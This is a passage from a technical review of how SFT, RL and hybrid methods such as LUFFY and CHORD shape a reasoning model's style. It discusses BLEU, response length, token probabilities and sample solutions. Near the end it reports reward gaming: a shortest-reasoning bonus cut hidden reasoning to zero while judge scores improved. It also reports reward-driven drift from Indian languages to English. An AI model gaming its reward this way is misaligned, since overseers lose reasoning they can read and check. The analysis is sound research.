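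## Measuring how much of the expert's style the model copies

Yan and colleagues attribute LUFFY's results partly to selective imitation. They say SFT trains a model to copy the surface features of DeepSeek-R1's traces, while LUFFY trains it to copy the useful reasoning. Testing this claim requires measuring style as well as accuracy. Style also matters because a verbose model costs more to run and people may need to read its reasoning.

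Researchers have measured style in four ways: text overlap with the expert, response length, changes in token probabilities, and reading samples.

### Text overlap

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) that a text shares with a reference. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs there. If the model's text has length $c$ and the reference has length $r$, then

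$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100\,B\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & c \ge r \\ e^{1-r/c} & c < r. \end{cases}$$

An exact copy scores 100. The factor $B$, the brevity penalty, stops a very short text from scoring well with a few safe phrases.

Yan and colleagues calculated BLEU against DeepSeek-R1's solutions on 1,000 held-out samples, and average length on the six mathematics benchmarks.

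| Training | BLEU against DeepSeek-R1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 | 4,646 |
| LUFFY | 44.8 | 2,832 |
| Plain RL | 8.8 | not reported |

They conclude that SFT imitates rigidly and LUFFY selectively. But the brevity penalty alone could explain LUFFY's lower score. Suppose the held-out references average 4,200 tokens, the figure Limozin and colleagues assume for a trace, and the models' responses are as long as on the benchmarks. The penalty then multiplies LUFFY's score by about 0.62 and leaves SFT's unchanged. Without it, LUFFY would score about 73, so its text would overlap with DeepSeek-R1's more than SFT's does. This is only a possibility, since lengths on the held-out samples may differ, but reporting the penalty $B$ separately would show whether it explains the gap.

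The score for plain RL has the same problem. A 1,400-token response compared with a 4,200-token trace can score at most 13.5, even if every phrase in the response also occurs in the trace.

The comparison also lacks an upper reference point, the BLEU score between two DeepSeek-R1 solutions to the same problem. This would be easy to calculate because the training set's source collection has two to four traces per problem. Even with that reference point, BLEU would not distinguish style from content. Two solutions that use the same equations overlap whatever their style, and a good paraphrase scores low even though its content is the same.

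### Length

Average response length partly reflects failure, because the SFT model's incorrect solutions were often extremely long. If a quarter of its responses reached the 8,192-token limit, the rest would average only about 3,460 tokens.

A model can also write more than the expert it imitates. This happened when Yan and colleagues trained a model on the sum of the SFT and RL losses. Its responses lengthened steeply early in training, while LUFFY's grew gradually. A faithful copy would have stopped at the expert's length. The model probably learned to keep checking and restarting but not when to stop, because every trace in the training data reaches a correct answer and none shows what to do when an attempt is failing.

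Zhang and colleagues measured length for both versions of CHORD and their baselines. The table also lists each method's average accuracy on AMC and the two AIME tests.

| Source of the solutions | Length, mathematics | Length, tool use | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (expert data) | 6,132 | 315 | not reported |
| Model before training | 659 | 147 | 20.7 |
| One pass of SFT | 9,966 | 259 | 19.6 |
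| Best SFT checkpoint | 8,442 | 527 | 29.0 |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 1,322 | 119 | 25.3 |
| Best SFT checkpoint, then RL | 4,830 | 489 | 30.6 |
| RL alone | 1,423 | 118 | 24.6 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 6,081 | 197 | 32.3 |
| CHORD, token weights | 2,444 | 120 | 32.6 |

After one pass of SFT, the model's mathematics solutions were 63% longer than the expert's, but its accuracy was still slightly below where it started.

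Responses can also get longer without the model imitating the expert. On medical questions, RL alone raised the average response length from 402 to 685 tokens without using the expert's answers, which averaged only 550. Models trained with the two versions of CHORD produced responses more than twice as long as the expert's.

### Selective imitation or just less of it?

Imitation is selective if the model copies useful habits more than useless ones. LUFFY's lower BLEU score and shorter responses are consistent with selective imitation, but also with weaker imitation of everything. Weaker imitation is likely anyway, because LUFFY gives most expert tokens far less weight than SFT does.

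Two tests that Yan and colleagues did not run could help tell the two apart. The first is to stop an SFT run when its BLEU score reaches 44.8 and compare its accuracy with LUFFY's. If LUFFY did better, the difference would have to come from something other than the amount of copying. The second is to count specific habits, such as how often a solution checks a result or restates the problem.

CHORD provides better evidence. Its two versions differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but the one with token weights uses 40% as many tokens as the other. Much of the length of the expert's responses was therefore unnecessary for that accuracy. The reward penalized reaching the 16,000-token limit without an answer, but it did so for both versions.

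A model that first copies all of the expert's style can also end up with only part of it. In the corrected two-stage pipeline, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every expert token with equal weight. Its responses averaged about 5,000 tokens at the start of the RL stage, and RL gradually shortened them to about 3,700 while the training reward kept rising. So shorter, more accurate responses are not evidence that selecting parts of the expert's style has to happen during imitation.

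LUFFY and ReLIFT moved closer to the expert's style as their responses lengthened during training. Ma and colleagues interpret the longer responses as more thorough reasoning in ReLIFT, and Fu and colleagues say the same of SRFT. The Llama runs are a reason to doubt that interpretation, because the responses of LUFFY and ReLIFT quickly lengthened towards the context limit while the training reward stayed low.

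The SFT model's BLEU score of 57.5 and length of 4,646 come from a model weakened by software bugs. The length is probably about right, because the corrected model started RL at a similar length, although on different problems. The BLEU score is less certain. Limozin and colleagues compared length and entropy but not text overlap, and the corrected model might match DeepSeek-R1 more closely. It would probably also produce fewer of the long, failed solutions that Yan and colleagues treat as typical of SFT, since it solves more problems.

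### Reading the solutions

Zhang and colleagues print several models' solutions to an easy problem, and these samples show what kind of text the extra tokens contain. The problem asks how long a bus trip takes if the bus leaves at 7:43 and arrives at 8:22.

- The untrained model makes a borrowing error and answers 61 minutes.
- The model trained with RL alone splits the trip at 8:00, adds 17 and 22, and stops at 39.
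- The SFT model thinks aloud, repeats "Let me think" many times and recalculates the same sum. One of its extra checks gives 77 minutes, which it dismisses before settling on 39.
- CHORD with a decaying $\mu$ opens with the same two sentences as the SFT model and solves the problem three ways, without the slip.
- CHORD with token weights opens almost exactly like the RL model, then confirms the answer with a second method.

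The last sample fits how the tokens are weighted. An instruction-tuned model gives DeepSeek-R1's chatty opening a probability near zero, so it gets almost no weight. A decision to check the result is more likely to have an intermediate probability, which gets a high weight. This would let the model learn to check results without copying the chatty style.

However, the sample is less tidy than that summary suggests. The model states the answer, 39, before calculating it, and repeats both methods after its reasoning has ended. The sample also covers only one easy problem, which the researchers chose. The lengths in the table are stronger evidence that token weighting keeps solutions concise.

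Readers can also mistake careful-looking text for careful reasoning. Yan and colleagues compare three solutions to an olympiad problem about cutting a regular 2,006-sided polygon into triangles. The task is to find the largest possible number of isosceles triangles with two "odd" sides. A side is odd if it splits the polygon's boundary into two parts that each have an odd number of edges. The SFT model runs past 8,192 tokens and ends up repeating fragments of text. The RL model uses 1,002 tokens, writes that the result is well known, and gives a wrong answer. LUFFY reaches the correct answer, 1,003, in 2,623 tokens.

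LUFFY's solution includes the statement that each such triangle uses one odd diagonal and one side of the polygon, a step the researchers label as logical verification. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the two odd sides of such a triangle always have equal length, so either both are edges of the polygon or neither is. The solution still has the form of a checked argument and reaches the right answer. A fairer assessment would use randomly chosen solutions and readers who don't know which model wrote them.

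### Changes in token probabilities

Fu and colleagues compared the probability of each response token before and after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT changed probabilities across the whole response, while RL changed them at only a few tokens and left those of numbers and statements in proofs largely unchanged. Across five mathematics benchmarks, most of RL's changes were close to zero. SRFT's changes were between those of SFT and RL in size.

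They also found that RL mostly changed tokens where the model had been uncertain. When they blocked the RL gradient on low-entropy tokens, performance stayed about the same.

Part of this contrast comes from the source of the training text. A model's own rollouts consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigned high probability, leaving little room for an increase, while expert traces contain more low-probability tokens. SFT also used a learning rate five times as high as RL's, which may account for some of the difference.

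The measure shows how much a probability changed but not whether the change mattered. Replacing "To find" with "Okay, let me find" shifts several probabilities without changing the mathematics, while changing a single token can lead to a different line of reasoning. The measure also captures distance from the starting model, not closeness to the expert. A developer could measure closeness by calculating the model's average log-probability on expert traces it did not train on.

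To address part of this problem, Fu and colleagues map models by how far their token probabilities are from those of three reference models: the base model, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. SFT moved the model further from the base than RL did. When RL followed SFT, accuracy improved while the model moved part of the way back toward the base. They take this as a sign that SFT had gone too far and made the later RL less effective. The corrected pipeline suggests a less worrying explanation, that RL removed some of the verbosity the model had copied from the expert and kept the skill.

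### Conventions that the reward ignores

Some of what a model learns from expert traces has no effect on its reward, such as the language it answers in or how clearly it sets out its steps. In an October 2026 technical report, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues document how RL can remove such a convention. Their 30-billion-parameter model, from the company Gnani.AI, is for English and eight Indian languages. After SFT, it answered in the right script 93.5% to 99.1% of the time in one set of multilingual tests. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics, structured output, workplace tool use and multiple-choice questions, with no reward for language.

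On a test of finding answers in Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. This change was fast, as the released checkpoint appears to come from step 40. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers still in the right script. Those answers are not a random sample, but the result suggests that the model could still read the passages and that the main change was in its output language.

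English responses did earn 0.17 more reward on average, though, almost entirely on structured output and workplace tasks, so the reward encouraged English. Conventions that the reward covers can change just as much in the other direction. Accuracy on 5,000 MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, and putting more answers in the required box could account for 94% of that gain.

A hybrid that keeps some SFT running might prevent such losses. A simple model shows how much SFT this would take. Suppose the convention comes down to one choice, which the model makes with probability $q$ and the expert always makes. Dropping the convention raises the expected reward by $\Delta$, and the SFT loss has weight $c$. SFT then pushes the raw score for following the convention up by $c(1-q)$, and RL pushes it down by $\Delta\,q(1-q)$. The two balance at

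$$q = \frac{c}{\Delta} \quad \text{if } c < \Delta,$$

and otherwise $q$ approaches 1. With $\Delta = 0.17$ and $c = 0.05$, the model would follow the convention only about 30% of the time. If dropping it brings no extra reward, any constant weight is enough in principle. Real losses also differ in how they average over tokens, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

The hybrids would therefore offer different amounts of protection. CHORD with token weights keeps its SFT term on throughout training. LUFFY, HPT and ReLIFT stop imitating the expert on problems the model reliably solves, so their protection fades as the model learns to solve more of them. All of them would preserve the expert's conventions, which may not be the ones a developer wants. For example, training on English mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1 doesn't teach a model to keep answering in Hindi.

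None of the five studies in this section tests whether a continuing SFT term preserves unrewarded conventions in a hybrid, but the solution lengths in CHORD give a hint. After one pass of SFT, RL shortened mathematics solutions from 9,966 tokens to 1,322, slightly below the length from RL alone, so little of the expert's verbosity was left. CHORD with a decaying $\mu$ keeps a little SFT until the end, and its solutions stayed at the expert's length. But the pipeline that started from the best SFT checkpoint also kept fairly long solutions, with no SFT during RL, so how thoroughly the model first learned the style evidently matters too. A CHORD run in which $\mu$ falls to zero would show whether the solutions stay long because of the continuing SFT or because of how well the model first learned the style.

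Raj and colleagues tried two fixes in unreleased versions of the model. One added a language reward, Indian-language instruction tasks and a repetition penalty. The passage test score, which had dropped from 36.5 to 17.2 in the released model, rose to 50.4 in this version. It is unclear from the experiment which addition was responsible.

The other repair is closer to a supervised term. Further RL against a judge model had made the model worse at following several conventions, including translating into the requested language. The researchers then trained the damaged model on its own responses to match the token probabilities of the checkpoint from before that RL. This recovered 81% of the drop in scores on the six affected benchmarks, although the prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Supervision on every token can evidently restore conventions on tasks outside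 the training data. However, the training also lowered some scores that the RL had not damaged, and because it took place after the RL, it does not show that a hybrid would have prevented the damage.

The five studies don't measure legibility either, or how easily a person can follow and check the reasoning. Length and BLEU are poor substitutes because a long imitation can be full of repetition. Rewarding only the final answer does little to keep reasoning legible, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of languages showed. In the judge experiment, the judge never saw the model's hidden reasoning. When Raj and colleagues added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved.

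For a direct test, researchers could start three runs from the same SFT checkpoint: RL alone, RL with a small constant SFT weight, and RL with an SFT weight that declines to zero. They would track conventions that don't affect the reward, such as which language the model reasons in and whether it separates its reasoning from the final solution. To measure legibility, they could take a set of correct solutions, introduce an error into one step of each, and count how often readers find it.
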